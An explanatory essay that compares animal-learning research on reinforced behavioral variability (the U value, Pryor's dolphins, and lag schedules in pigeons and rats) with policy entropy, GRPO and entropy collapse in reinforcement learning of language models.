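# Reinforcing behavioral variability in animals and entropy collapse in language model reinforcement learning

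## What do behavioral variability and policy entropy measure?

A porpoise began to vary its behavior more when its trainers rewarded only new behavior. By contrast, rewarding a language model only for correct answers usually makes its outputs less varied. Sometimes the drop is so sharp that researchers call it entropy collapse, meaning that the randomness of the model's outputs falls toward zero during training.

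Psychologists who study animal learning usually measure variability with a statistic called the U value, while machine learning researchers track policy entropy. Both derive from Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, but they are less comparable than this shared origin suggests.

### Reward and variation in animals

An operant is a class of behavior whose consequences change its frequency. In 1938, the psychologist B. F. Skinner defined such classes by their outcome, not by the exact movement. Neuringer and Jensen (2012), in *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant*, give the example of a rat that presses a lever with its left paw, its right paw or its snout. All three presses count as one operant because they close the same switch and produce the same food pellet. An operant therefore contains some variety, and the experimenter decides which differences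 count.

A contingency is the rule that determines which behavior earns reward. One contingency gives food for every lever press. Another, which psychologists call a lag 5 schedule, gives food for a series of pecks only if it differs from each of the last five series. Extinction means withholding reward from behavior that used to earn it. Shaping means rewarding approximations to a target behavior while gradually raising the requirement. For example, a trainer might feed a rat at first for facing a lever, later only for touching it, and finally only for pressing it.

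Shaping depends on variation in the animal's repertoire, which is all the behavior it already produces, however rarely. A trainer cannot reward a rat for touching a lever until the rat touches it, and a rat that always faced the lever in the same way would never reach the next step. Nergaard and Holth (2020) state in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* that, in both evolution and learning, selection without a continuing source of variation can only narrow the existing range.

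### Reward and variation in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and the text written so far. A sampling program then draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The probabilities make up the model's policy. Before any reinforcement learning, developers train the model to predict a large body of text, which produces the base model.

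In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the model answers problems whose solutions a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The program pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (Some researchers use 1 and −1, among them Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*.) A common algorithm for turning these payments into changes in the model is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It samples a group of answers to one problem and compares each answer with the rest of its group:

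advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that two of the eight answers in a group are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. These values are the same under either coding of the reward because the division removes the difference in scale. Every token receives its answer's advantage. The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

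If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. Hao and colleagues describe a gradual version of this, in which the advantages separate good answers from bad ones less well as the sampled answers become more alike, and training stagnates. GRPO depends on variation in reward, so eight correct answers all get zero advantage even if each uses a different method.

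### The U value

Researchers who want to count variability in an animal need a fixed list of things it can do. The usual arrangement gives a pigeon two keys, left and right, and treats a set number of pecks as one response. Four pecks on two keys allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sequences, from LLLL to RRRR. If n is the number of possible sequences and p is the share of trials on which the bird produced a given sequence, then

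U = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where the sum runs over all n sequences and a sequence that never occurs adds zero. The numerator is the entropy of the bird's responses in bits, and the denominator is the highest entropy that n sequences allow. A bird that always produces the same sequence has U = 0, and a bird that produces all 16 equally often has U = 1.

A bird that spends half its trials on LLLL and divides the other half evenly among the remaining 15 sequences produces each of those 15 on one trial in 30. LLLL contributes 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, and the other 15 contribute a total of 0.5 × log₂ 30, or about 2.45 bits. The sum is 2.95 bits out of a maximum of 4, so U is about 0.74.

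A U of 0.74 seems fairly high for a bird that repeats the same sequence on half its trials. A second bird that used only eight of the 16 sequences, all equally often, would have a quite different pattern but almost the same score, log₂ 8 / log₂ 16 = 0.75. In *An Analysis of U-Value as a Measure of Variability*, Kong, McEwan and colleagues (2017) simulated such cases and concluded that comparing U values is meaningless without knowing how many options each subject used. They recommend reporting that number, along with the difference between the observed U and the highest U possible with that many options. That difference is 0.26 for the bird that favors LLLL and zero for the bird that uses eight sequences.

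The denominator is also a problem because it depends on how many options the experimenter lists. Four options in equal use give U = 1 if only four exist, 0.5 if 16 exist and about 0.41 if 30 exist, although the animal's behavior is identical in all three cases. Short sessions also lower the score. Eight pecks on two keys allow 256 sequences, so a pigeon that completes 50 trials without repeating a sequence can score at most 0.71. Kong and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that U would be very low for 3,000 different sequences out of 6,561 possible ones, since their own formula gives 0.91.

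A more serious limit of U is that it does not depend on the order of responses. A bird that repeatedly runs through all 16 sequences in the same order has U = 1, even though anyone who has watched one full round can predict every later trial. In the simulations by Kong and colleagues, 100 responses that cycled through four options in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 scored 1.0, as did 25 repetitions of each option in turn. Computer-generated random responses scored 0.98, because random draws rarely come out exactly even.

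A sequence can also have a U below 1 even though no outcome helps predict the next. Neuringer and Jensen describe an urn with 800 red and 200 green balls, from which someone draws a ball, notes its color and puts it back. They call this process stochastic because each draw is independent of the others, and they reserve "random" for stochastic processes whose outcomes are also equally likely. The urn's U is 0.72, while a strict alternation of red and green has a U of 1 despite having no uncertainty.

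Real animals produce predictable patterns of this kind. Nergaard and Holth describe an experiment by the psychologist Armando Machado in which the more a bird had favored one key over the other, the less likely a peck on that key was to earn food. The birds ended up strictly alternating between left and right.

Neuringer and Jensen nonetheless present U as an index of unpredictability. Nergaard and Holth object that a single value for a whole session reflects only how often each option occurred. They are right, at least when U is used alone, because the cycling bird responds in a fixed order and still has a U of 1. Researchers can correct much of this problem by counting pairs of successive responses. The cycle 1, 2, 3, 4 contains only four of the 16 possible pairs (12, 23, 34 and 41), so U computed over overlapping pairs drops from 1 to 0.5. Neuringer and Jensen also list measures that depend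 on order, including the probability of each response given the previous one and statistical tests for randomness.

### Policy entropy

Nobody can read a pigeon's response probabilities, so U has to come from counts. A language model computes its probabilities explicitly, and a researcher can take the entropy of each choice directly. If π(a | s) is the probability of token a given the text so far, s, the token-level entropy at that point is

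H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when one token has probability 1. Policy entropy is the average of H over all the positions in a large sample of the model's own answers.

Papers average entropy differently. Hao and colleagues pool all the tokens in a group of answers, so longer answers count more. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, average within each answer first and then across answers. For one answer of 100 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.1 and another of 900 tokens with a mean of 0.5, pooling gives 0.46 and averaging by answer gives 0.30. Values from two papers may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the models. Within one paper, the measure appears fairly robust, since Hao and colleagues report that an estimate from the training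 problems carries over well to unseen ones.

Xu and colleagues measured a policy entropy of only about 0.25 at the start of training in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized for mathematics. In natural logarithms, that is the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93 and 7 percent. The average would be the same if 36 percent of tokens were even choices between two options and the rest were certain, so it does not show how uncertainty is distributed across tokens. Researchers do not usually divide policy entropy by its maximum, as the calculation of U requires. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is about 11.5, so dividing 0.25 by it would give about 0.02. Grammar and arithmetic leave very few sensible continuations at most positions in a solution, so a value this low does not imply near-total repetition.

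Unlike U, policy entropy takes account of order within an answer. Each token's entropy is conditional on everything that precedes it, so a model that wrote out the 16 peck sequences in a fixed order, with certainty at each step, would have an entropy of zero, whereas the bird had a U of 1. The weakness of policy entropy is that it measures uncertainty about tokens, and choosing one token over another may not change the solution.

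A model that uses only one method to solve a problem can have higher policy entropy than a model that uses two. For example, one model solves every quadratic equation by completing the square, but at every tenth token it chooses with equal probability among "so", "thus", "hence" and "therefore". Everything else it writes is certain, so its policy entropy, averaged over its tokens, is ln 4 / 10, or about 0.14. A second model chooses at its first token between completing the square and factoring, with equal probability, and then writes 99 tokens without any uncertainty. Its policy entropy is ln 2 / 100, or about 0.007, which is one twentieth of the first model's.

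In real models, variety in wording may well go along with variety in method, but the definition of policy entropy does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested. A fall in entropy could remove mostly synonyms, and a training method that keeps entropy high could be preserving little else. The pigeon experiments have the same problem. The experimenter chose sequences of four pecks as the unit, but the bird may have learned something smaller, such as when to switch keys.

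### Coverage

Neither entropy depends on whether any of the varied behavior succeeds. For language models, researchers use a separate measure, pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems in a test. With k = 1 it reduces to ordinary accuracy.

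Two models can rank in opposite order on accuracy and coverage. Suppose one model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 50 percent. Suppose another model has a 0.3 probability of solving each problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 30 percent, but its pass@10 is about 97 percent. A user who wants one answer should prefer the first model, but the second looks more promising for further reinforcement learning because its samples will include correct answers to every problem, which can earn reward.

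Avg@k, unlike pass@k, is the average accuracy over k answers to each problem. Xu and colleagues report Avg@32 on the 30 problems of AIME24, a set from an American mathematics competition. Averaging over 32 answers gives a steadier estimate of pass@1 than using one answer per problem, but it does not measure coverage.

Coverage is also narrower than diversity. A model can get a perfect pass@k by solving every problem with the same method, because additional methods don't raise the score once one answer is right. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly would have about a 63 percent chance of hitting the correct answer at least once in 1,000 attempts. Coverage also depends on the sampling settings. Xu and colleagues test their models with a "top-p" value of 0.7, which limits each draw to the smallest set of most probable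 tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 70 percent. If one token has a probability of 93 percent and another has 7 percent, the second is never sampled, and neither is any solution that begins with it.

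## What happened when porpoises were rewarded only for new behavior?

The porpoises were two female rough-toothed dolphins (*Steno bredanensis*) at Sea Life Park, an oceanarium in Hawaii. Karen Pryor, the park's head trainer, published the study with Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly in 1969 as *The Creative Porpoise*. In *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior*, Pryor and Chase (2014) explain that the study used the word "porpoise" as a courtesy to a scientific adviser to the park, who preferred it for all small cetaceans.

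The first dolphin, Malia, began inventing behavior during public shows without anyone having planned it. The trainers then deliberately repeated the procedure with the second, Hou. Both dolphins eventually did things nobody had taught them. But the trainers often broke their rule of rewarding only new behavior, and the study had no comparison animal that could earn fish without doing anything new.

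### Malia's shows

Pryor and another trainer, Ingrid Kang, thought the shows had become too polished. They decided to demonstrate the first step in training, which is to reward something an animal happens to do until the animal repeats it on purpose. Guddemi's *The Creative Dolphin Climbs the Semiotic Scaffolding* retells what happened next, based on Pryor's 1975 book, *Lads Before the Wind*. The trainers let Malia into the tank without giving any of her usual cues. She slapped her tail on the water, a common sign of frustration in dolphins, and got a fish for it. She then slapped her tail for the rest of the show.

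In the next show, the trainers gave no fish for tail slaps. After several unrewarded slaps, Malia breached, throwing herself into the air and landing on her side, and the trainers rewarded breaching with fish until the show ended. Each later show followed the same pattern. After 14 shows in three days, the trainers felt they were running out of ordinary dolphin behavior to reward.

In the fifteenth show, Malia picked up speed, rolled onto her back, stuck her tail in the air and coasted about 15 feet. The trainers rewarded this, and she repeated it a dozen times, going farther each time. When the glide stopped earning fish in the next show, she tried a few other things and then leapt upside down in an arc. Over the next few weeks, according to Pryor and Chase, she also swam in a corkscrew and drew curved lines in the silt on the tank floor with the tip of her dorsal fin.

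Pryor's later essay *Creative Dolphins* tells a much shorter story. Malia gets a fish for one tail slap and nothing for the next, and about a minute later she glides upside down. This makes the glide look like an immediate response to one unrewarded slap. The longer version is more credible because it comes from a book written much closer to the events and gives the number of shows.

Malia's rule was also less strict than "only new behavior earns reward". Within a show, she could keep earning rewards by repeating the same behavior, but that behavior no longer earned rewards in later shows. This resembles a lag schedule, except that the comparison was between shows instead of between single responses, and the list of behaviors that no longer earned rewards grew with every show.

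### Hou's training

Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist at the research institute next to the park, saw Malia's performances and urged the trainers to repeat the procedure with proper records. The U.S. Office of Naval Research paid for the work. Hou was a juvenile who had never performed in shows, and Pryor remembers her as timid and slow to learn skills.

When Hou made a qualifying movement, the trainer blew a short blast on a whistle during the movement and then threw her a small fish. Earlier pairings with food had made the whistle a reward in itself, which psychologists call a conditioned reinforcer. It also marked the exact movement that had earned the fish. The immediate signal matters because a dolphin cannot eat mid-leap, and Pryor and Chase cite a 1948 experiment in which a half-second delay between response and reward prevented most or all learning.

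The trainer and two observers watched each session. One observer was above the water, and the other looked from below through the glass wall of the tank. All three spoke over headsets, and a single tape recorded their comments together with the whistle. The team then transcribed the tape in 15-second intervals and drew cumulative records, which are graphs of the running total of each response. The line is steep when the animal responds often and flat when it stops responding.

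The trainer had to decide on the spot whether a movement was novel. The 1969 paper defined novelty as "any movement that was not part of the normal swimming action of the animal." A tail slap therefore counted as novel, although dolphins slap their tails all the time. The plan to reward a different type of response in each session pushed Hou toward behavior that was new in the ordinary sense.

For 14 sessions, rewarding only new behavior mostly did not work. Hou started each session with whatever had earned fish in the previous one and, when it failed, swam around the tank in circles. In one early session, the trainer stopped rewarding porpoising, a smooth leap out of the water and back in. This produced a new sequence, in which Hou porpoised in front of the trainer, entered the water upside down, turned right side up, swam in a large circle and returned to porpoise again. But she repeated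 this sequence 25 times in 12.5 minutes, then stopped and laid her head against the edge of the pool at the trainer's feet.

In session 15, Hou tried three behaviors that had earned fish before, but none earned any this time. She went back to circling but added a tail slap, which the trainer rewarded. By the end of the session she had slapped her tail 17 times all over the tank, mixing the slaps with other behavior.

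Session 16 began after a break of about ten minutes. Hou became extremely active as soon as the trainer appeared and began with twisting breaches, landing on her belly and her back. She also somersaulted in mid-air 44 times during the session. Between these flips she performed some previously rewarded behavior and three other responses new to the team: an upside-down tail slap, a sideways swipe with the tail and an aerial spin. Guddemi counts eight behaviors in all, four of them completely new.

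Hou kept producing new types of response in later sessions, but her record does not show that her behavior within a session was close to random. The rule allowed repetition within a session, and she did 44 flips in one of them.

Later accounts disagree about when the burst occurred. Pryor and Chase place it on the 16th day of training, while Guddemi, following Pryor's book, places it in the 16th session. Hou had two or three sessions a day, so her 16th session would have fallen between the sixth and eighth days. The 16th session is more likely to be right, because the book describes the 15th session and the short break between the two. Pryor and Chase also mention cumulative records for 32 sessions in one place and 33 sessions of training in another, but this difference doesn't affect the interpretation.

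Training ended when Hou's behavior had become so complex that the trainers had difficulty telling her movements apart and describing them. Everything she did was within the range observed in her species, but Malia did things that the trainers had never seen in any species of dolphin.

### Departures from the plan

Hou would probably have stopped participating if the trainers had followed the rule strictly, so they sometimes rewarded old behavior to keep her responding. They also shaped some movements they had chosen, to break up her circling. A shaped movement could then earn one reward in the next session so that it would not disappear. The 1969 paper illustrates four "novel" behaviors, and the caption reproduced in Pryor's essay states that one of them, the tailwalk, was shaped.

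The trainers also gave Hou fish that she had not earned. Bateson recalled that he and the other scientists objected that this broke the rules, and that the trainer replied that she would lose the porpoise otherwise. These fish came without a whistle, so they probably did little to strengthen any particular movement, but they kept Hou from becoming as frustrated as she would have been without them.

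The shaping is the most damaging of these departures. *Dolphin Mental Abilities*, a critical account of the research, calls it the main scientific objection to the experiment with Hou. Responses that the trainer designed cannot count as the animal's inventions. But the objection applies much less to session 16, where Hou produced four new responses too quickly for anyone to have shaped them one by one.

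### Did the trainers reinforce novelty itself?

Bateson believed that Hou and Malia had learned that no two training sessions were alike. He called this deutero-learning, or learning about the context in which one learns. He pointed out that an animal has to compare several sessions to discover such a rule. This would explain why both dolphins changed suddenly after about 15 sessions.

Many psychologists have also concluded that reward can strengthen novelty in the same way it strengthens a lever press. In *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, Holth (2012) notes that behavior analysts have repeatedly cited the 1969 study as demonstrating this, but argues that a close reading of the original report leaves the claim questionable.

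He has good reason for doubt, because a simpler process could account for most of the record. The trainer started each session by withholding reward for the behavior that had earned it in the previous session. Animals tend to vary their behavior more when reward stops, as Pryor and Chase acknowledge. The trainer then rewarded one of the resulting movements, which became frequent, and withdrew the reward again in the next session. Repeating this cycle would produce a long series of different behaviors even if the dolphin never learned that new behavior earned reward.

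Older behavior would also return from time to time. *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires* (Epstein, 1987) lists the 1969 study among examples of resurgence, in which behavior that worked in the past comes back when more recent behavior stops working. Hou's three attempts at the start of session 15 fit this description, as do the old responses she mixed into session 16.

The simpler account has more trouble with the beginning of session 16. If Hou had learned only to repeat whatever had last earned fish, she should have started with plain tail slaps, just as she had started earlier sessions with the latest success. Instead she started with twisting breaches, before the trainer had withheld anything from her in that session. Missed rewards had not reliably made her inventive before, either, given the 25 repetitions of a single sequence. Still, Hou had just come from a session in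 which she earned fish while mixing tail slaps with other movements, and this may simply have made her more active in general. The start of one session by one animal is not enough to choose between these explanations. (The wider dispute, over whether reward ever acts on variability itself, rests mostly on experiments with pigeons and rats.)

A yoked control, which is rewarded whenever the experimental animal is but does not have to vary its behavior, would have helped show whether the requirement to do something new made Hou inventive. For example, a third dolphin could have received a whistle and a fish whenever Hou did, regardless of what it was doing. If it had become as inventive as Hou, the requirement could not have been the cause, whereas the case for the requirement would be much stronger if the third dolphin had settled into a routine.

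The study also did not measure how much the dolphins invented before training. Pryor's essay suggests that they invented a lot. Before the shows, staff tried to drive two rough-toothed dolphins into another tank with a net, and the animals took turns lifting the weighted edge so that the other could swim underneath. The 1969 paper reports that, in the years after training, Hou learned to leap over tank partitions and Malia once skidded across six feet of wet pavement to tap a trainer on the ankle. These acts are hard to attribute to the training. Pryor writes that Malia had also launched herself onto the deck on her own and that Kang then taught her to do it on a hand signal, but the essay does not make clear whether this happened before or after the ankle incident.

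Malia and Hou worked under a rule that roughly favored novelty, and both produced behavior that nobody had shaped. In Hou's case, three observers recorded it as it happened. This shows that such a result is possible, but two animals are too few to show how often the training would succeed, and without a control we can't tell which part of it was responsible. Guddemi suggests that the procedure revealed, and perhaps released, a creativity the animals already had, and nothing in the record rules this out.

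### Later training of dolphins

Trainers have since taught many animals to vary their behavior on a signal, usually under an easier rule. *The “Creative Dolphin” Revisited* (Kuczaj and Eskelinen, 2014) describes work with three male bottlenose dolphins in Key Largo, Florida, named Alfonz (about 20 years old), Kimbit (about 20) and Leo (about 10). Each time a trainer gave the "vary" signal, the dolphin had to do something it had not yet done in that session. Well-practiced behavior counted, as did a new combination of old movements.

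The dolphins needed 69, 69 and 74 sessions to reach the criterion of four consecutive sessions with at least three different behaviors and no repetition. In the tests that followed, each trial continued until the dolphin repeated itself or the trainer ended it. The dolphins failed at the first opportunity to vary in only 9 of 161 trials. Leo averaged 9.6 different behaviors per trial, with a longest run of 24, while Alfonz averaged 7.2 and Kimbit between five and six.

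Kuczaj and Eskelinen describe this as a test of memory more than of creativity, since the dolphin has to remember what it has already done. But combinations counted as separate behaviors, so a long run without repetition could come from a large repertoire instead. Six simple movements, used alone or together, allow 63 combinations. A dolphin that picked among these at random, with no memory at all, would produce about 9.6 different ones on average before its first repetition, which is Leo's score. This does not show that Leo lacked memory, because real dolphins do not pick evenly and some combinations may be physically impossible.

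The dolphins seem to have chosen new behaviors more systematically than at random. In roughly a fifth of cases, they kept the first movement of the previous behavior and changed what came after it, for example by whistling while waving a fin and then whistling while sinking. Alfonz and Leo also added a movement to the previous behavior in 24 and 17 percent of cases. Kimbit did this in only 5 percent, and the researchers could not identify a strategy in about half of his cases.

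All three dolphins also did things that trainers had never rewarded before, although the rule did not require it. Leo did so most often and Kimbit least. *An Analysis of Innovate Training in Bottlenose Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)* (Van Steyn, Koepke and Reiss, 2019) reports that two dolphins trained with a procedure from the National Aquarium in Baltimore also sometimes did something novel when they only had to do something different. Requiring dolphins to do something different may therefore be enough to produce some novelty. But an animal may already have performed a behavior that trainers have never rewarded, and neither study compared the dolphins with others that were not required to do something different.

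Kuczaj and Eskelinen cite one finding that is relevant to the doubts about Hou. In 1998 work by Eduardo Mercado and colleagues, dolphins could repeat their last behavior on one signal and avoid it on another. Frustration at missed rewards would not explain this, because it should make an animal more variable whichever signal it sees. The dolphins must have learned when to vary. This is a weaker claim than saying they had learned to be original, since an animal can avoid its last behavior without inventing a new one.

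The largest study in bottlenose dolphins is *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus) Is Both Creative and Cognitively Stimulating* (Yeater, Dudzinski and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested seven males and five females at a marine institute in Roatán, Honduras. Trainers gave a hand signal and rewarded each dolphin for choosing a behavior that differed from its earlier ones. Using four measures from a test of human creativity, the researchers scored how many different behaviors each dolphin produced, how much these differed in type and energy, how complex they were and how original they were. Under the strictest grade of originality, they called a behavior "invented" if nobody had seen it before among those the dolphin performed on cue.

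Yeater and colleagues explain that in Honduras, a chain of movements failed if it began with a behavior that the dolphin had already produced. The dolphins in Florida had often passed by adding something to such a behavior. Several dolphins in Honduras still invented behavior, and the twelve differed widely on all four measures.

Dolphins with less experience of the task produced fewer behaviors, but this comparison cannot establish that the training gradually makes an animal more inventive, because age could explain the difference equally well. The four dolphins with less than five years of experience were all 11 or younger when tested, and the eight with more experience were all at least 14. The institute had also introduced the task as entertainment for the animals and had not kept systematic records of how much each one practiced.

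### Walruses

Pryor and Chase say that researchers have published very little on how such training works, with the exception of a 2008 study of walruses by Ronald Schusterman and Colleen Reichmuth. The study used a male, Sivuqaq, and a female, Siku, both 12 years old and raised in captivity from the age of two weeks. Trainers had already taught them to make sounds in air on cue, ten for Sivuqaq and eight for Siku. The walruses had never earned food for making sounds under water, but staff had listened to them there for several years and mostly heard quiet buzzes and groans.

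Each walrus had about ten training sessions in air over three months. The trainer rewarded the first sound of a session with an "okay" and a fish, and after that rewarded only sounds that the trainer judged clearly different from the preceding ones. At first, the walruses repeated the rewarded sound several times, showed mild frustration and then switched to another trained sound or to a harsh call. As training went on, they switched after fewer repetitions, and their sounds became more varied. They began to bend the pitch of old sounds, blend several into one, and make some sounds that were new to their trainers.

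The researchers then moved the procedure underwater for one or two short sessions with each animal. Sivuqaq produced loud knocks, rasps and bell-like tones, which staff had rarely or never heard from him, and combined them with moans. Siku also produced many different sounds and combinations. The years of listening provide a baseline that the 1969 study lacked, and the short sessions left trainers little time to shape particular sounds by accident.

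The study had no yoked control either, and the early sessions in air look much like Hou's, with repetition, frustration and then a switch. Sivuqaq's knocks and bells were also new to his trainers, but he very likely inherited the capacity to make them. Wild male walruses sing long songs of knocks, taps and bell-like tones during the breeding season, and Sivuqaq had occasionally made a faint tapping sound at that time of year as he approached maturity. He had probably not learned the sounds from wild males, because he had lived among people since he was two weeks old.

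## Can a reward schedule make pigeons and rats vary their behavior?

Reward usually makes behavior less varied, even when the rule for earning it allows variation. In a 1951 experiment by Antonitis, rats earned the same reward of food wherever they poked their noses along a horizontal slot 50 centimeters long. With continued training, they came to poke at only one or a few places.

Hou's training suggested that a rule requiring variety could reverse this narrowing, but her trainers had to judge novelty by eye and had no comparison animal. A machine can apply the rule to a pigeon pecking two keys, record every peck and run the same test with a comparison animal.

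### Schwartz's pigeons

In 1980, the psychologist Barry Schwartz gave 12 pigeons a task with many correct solutions. Each bird had two keys and a five-by-five grid of lights, with the top left light on. A peck on the left key moved the light one column to the right, and a peck on the right key moved it one row down. Four pecks on each key, in any order, brought the light to the bottom right corner and earned food. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial with a timeout, a short period when the bird could not earn food.

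Four left and four right pecks can occur in 70 orders, but in *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons*, each bird settled on one dominant sequence. For most birds, this was LLLLRRRR or RRRRLLLL. Even after 40 sessions, about a third of trials still ended in error, with a fifth peck on one key.

Schwartz then gave food only when a sequence differed from the one on the previous trial and still had four pecks on each key. The birds earned food on 36 percent of trials. Their long experience with the easier rule might have caused this, so Schwartz (1982), in *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement*, tried again with untrained pigeons. He later taught the same birds to alternate between two sequences, which would have satisfied the new rule on every trial, and then tested them on that rule again. No bird in either experiment produced more than a few different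 sequences or earned more than half of the available food. Schwartz suggested that the pleasure of a reward makes animals repeat whatever came before it, even when repetition loses them food.

### Page and Neuringer's experiments

Page and Neuringer, in *Variability Is an Operant* (1985), argued that the limit of four pecks per key was the problem. Only 70 of the 256 possible sequences of eight pecks, or 27 percent, meet this limit. Their simulated bird, which pecked at random, earned food on 29 percent of trials, less often than Schwartz's pigeons had, so the pigeons would have lost food by switching to random pecking.

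The rule also rewarded birds for repeating a favorite sequence. LLLLRRRR earned no food if it directly followed another LLLLRRRR, but it counted as different and earned food again after a trial that ended in error with a fifth peck on one key. A bird could therefore get food on half its trials by alternating a single correct sequence with errors.

When Page and Neuringer dropped the limit and required only that a sequence differ from the last one (a lag 1 schedule), their pigeons earned food on more than 90 percent of trials. This alone is weak evidence of variety, because a bird can meet this requirement by alternating between two sequences.

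Neuringer (2004), in *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People*, blames the limit for the failure of Schwartz's birds to vary. The more detailed account by Nergaard and Holth only partly supports him. In Page and Neuringer's first experiment, birds earned significantly more food on a lag 5 schedule without the limit than on a lag 1 schedule with it, but the percentage of different sequences per session was almost the same. In the second experiment, which repeated Schwartz's procedure directly, the birds varied more with the limit than without it. Page and Neuringer attributed this to the lag 1 rule being easier for a bird to detect without the limit. The limit therefore better explains why Schwartz's birds earned so little food than why they varied so little.

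The third experiment raised the lag from 5 to 50, still with eight pecks per trial. The percentage of different sequences increased up to a lag of 25 and then fell slightly. At lag 50, the pigeons still earned food on most trials, though each sequence had to differ from all of the previous 50. The program carried the list of previous sequences over from one session to the next, so the first sequences in a session had to differ from the last ones in the session before.

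### Birds that could vary but did not have to

The variety under lag 50 could have come from missed rewards, because irregular reward can itself make animals more variable. Page and Neuringer tested this by using each bird as its own yoked control. A computer recorded which trials under lag 50 ended with food and which ended with a timeout, then replayed this record in later sessions. If the first, fifth and eighth trials had earned food, those trials earned food again, regardless of which keys the bird pecked. The bird still had to peck eight times to complete a trial. To keep simple patterns such as strict alternation from being counted as variety, Page and Neuringer calculated U for pairs and triplets of pecks as well as for single pecks.

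Variability dropped sharply in the yoked sessions, and the birds increasingly produced the easiest sequences, such as LLLLLLLL and RRRRRRRR. Variability rose again when Page and Neuringer restored the lag 50 schedule and fell again when they returned to yoked reward, so it is unlikely that the birds had simply become more repetitive over time.

Neuringer and Jensen report that many laboratories have replicated the difference between the two conditions. Nergaard and Holth also accept the difference, but they doubt that the yoked condition controls for everything in a lag schedule other than the requirement to vary. Their doubt matters for explaining why the requirement works.

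Reed (2023), in *Effect of signaled reinforcement on response variability*, found further evidence that the requirement to vary matters. He trained 16 rats on a lag 8 schedule with four lever presses per trial and played a half-second tone with the food for half of them. After 40 sessions, he switched the groups. All eight rats that gained the tone became more variable, while losing it had a less consistent effect. In a separate experiment without this requirement, the tone instead made the rats' sequences less variable.

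### Other ways to reward variety

A lag schedule depends only on whether a response has occurred recently. Other schedules take account of how often it has occurred.

The least-frequent-response schedule rewards only the option that the animal has used least. Blough used it in 1966 to make pigeons vary the time between pecks. He modeled the timing on radioactive decay, in which particles appear at random moments and short gaps are much more common than long ones. If a pigeon has a 50 percent chance of pecking in each second, about 500 of 1,000 gaps will last less than a second, 250 will last one to two seconds, and 125 will last two to three.

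Blough sorted the gaps between pecks into 16 bins, narrow for short gaps and wide for long ones, so that a random process would fill them equally. For the process just described, the first bin would end at about 0.09 seconds, and the last would contain every gap longer than four seconds. The apparatus counted the entries in each bin over the last 150 pecks. A peck could earn food only if its gap fell in the bin with the fewest entries.

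The birds came close to the random pattern, but they produced too many gaps under half a second. Long gaps also tended to cluster together, as did short ones. The schedule may have encouraged this clustering, because a bird that had neglected a bin could earn food several times in a row by repeating the same gap until the bin filled.

In 1967, Shimp applied Blough's idea to sequences of four pecks, but he counted every new peck as the end of a new sequence. A bird that had just pecked LLLL could repeat it with one more left peck, while a bird that had just pecked LLRR needed four more pecks to repeat it. Rewards for different sequences therefore came at different intervals, which may be why the birds' choices did not match a random model. Most later researchers have avoided this problem by using separate trials with a fixed number of pecks.

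Another weakness of lag schedules is that a bird that varies more also earns more food, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the requirement from the effect of the food. Machado (1989), in *Operant conditioning of behavioral variability using a percentile reinforcement schedule*, dealt with this by comparing each pigeon with its own recent performance. After every four-peck pattern, the program counted the trials since the bird had last produced that pattern. The pattern qualified for food if this interval was long compared with the bird's other recent intervals.

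For example, a percentile schedule might require an interval longer than 60 percent of the recent ones. As the bird becomes more variable, the intervals it has to exceed get longer, so the share of trials that qualify stays about the same. Machado could therefore change the variability requirement and the frequency of food separately. Neuringer reports that the birds varied as much as required and that the frequency of food had almost no influence.

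A threshold schedule rewards any response whose share of recent behavior is below a fixed limit. Denney and Neuringer used one in 1998 with rats that made four presses per trial across two levers. A program kept a count for each of the 16 possible sequences. When a rat completed a sequence, the program divided that sequence's count by the total of all the counts, and the rat got food if the result was low enough. After each reward, the program multiplied every count by 0.95, so a sequence from 14 rewards earlier counted about half as much as a new one.

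Neuringer and Jensen give the limit as 5 percent, while Nergaard and Holth give it as 9 percent. If the rats used all sixteen sequences equally, each would have a share of 6.25 percent. With a 9 percent limit, the rats could therefore have favored some sequences a little and still been rewarded for them, whereas a 5 percent limit would have rewarded only sequences used less than an equal share.

### Easy rules and strict rules

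Researchers can also change the threshold to require more or less variety. In 2002, Grunow and Neuringer gave four groups of rats two levers and a key. Each trial consisted of three responses, so there were 27 possible sequences. The strictest group earned food only for sequences with a share of at most 3.7 percent, the share each would have if all 27 were equally common. The other groups' limits were 5.5, 7.4 and 37 percent. Neuringer and Jensen (2010), in *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action*, report that the strictest group had the highest U values and the most lenient the lowest, with the other two in between.

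Grunow and Neuringer then made food less frequent, until a rat could earn it only about once every five minutes. Rats under the strictest variability requirement became slightly less variable and those under the most lenient became slightly more variable, but the differences between groups remained much larger than these changes.

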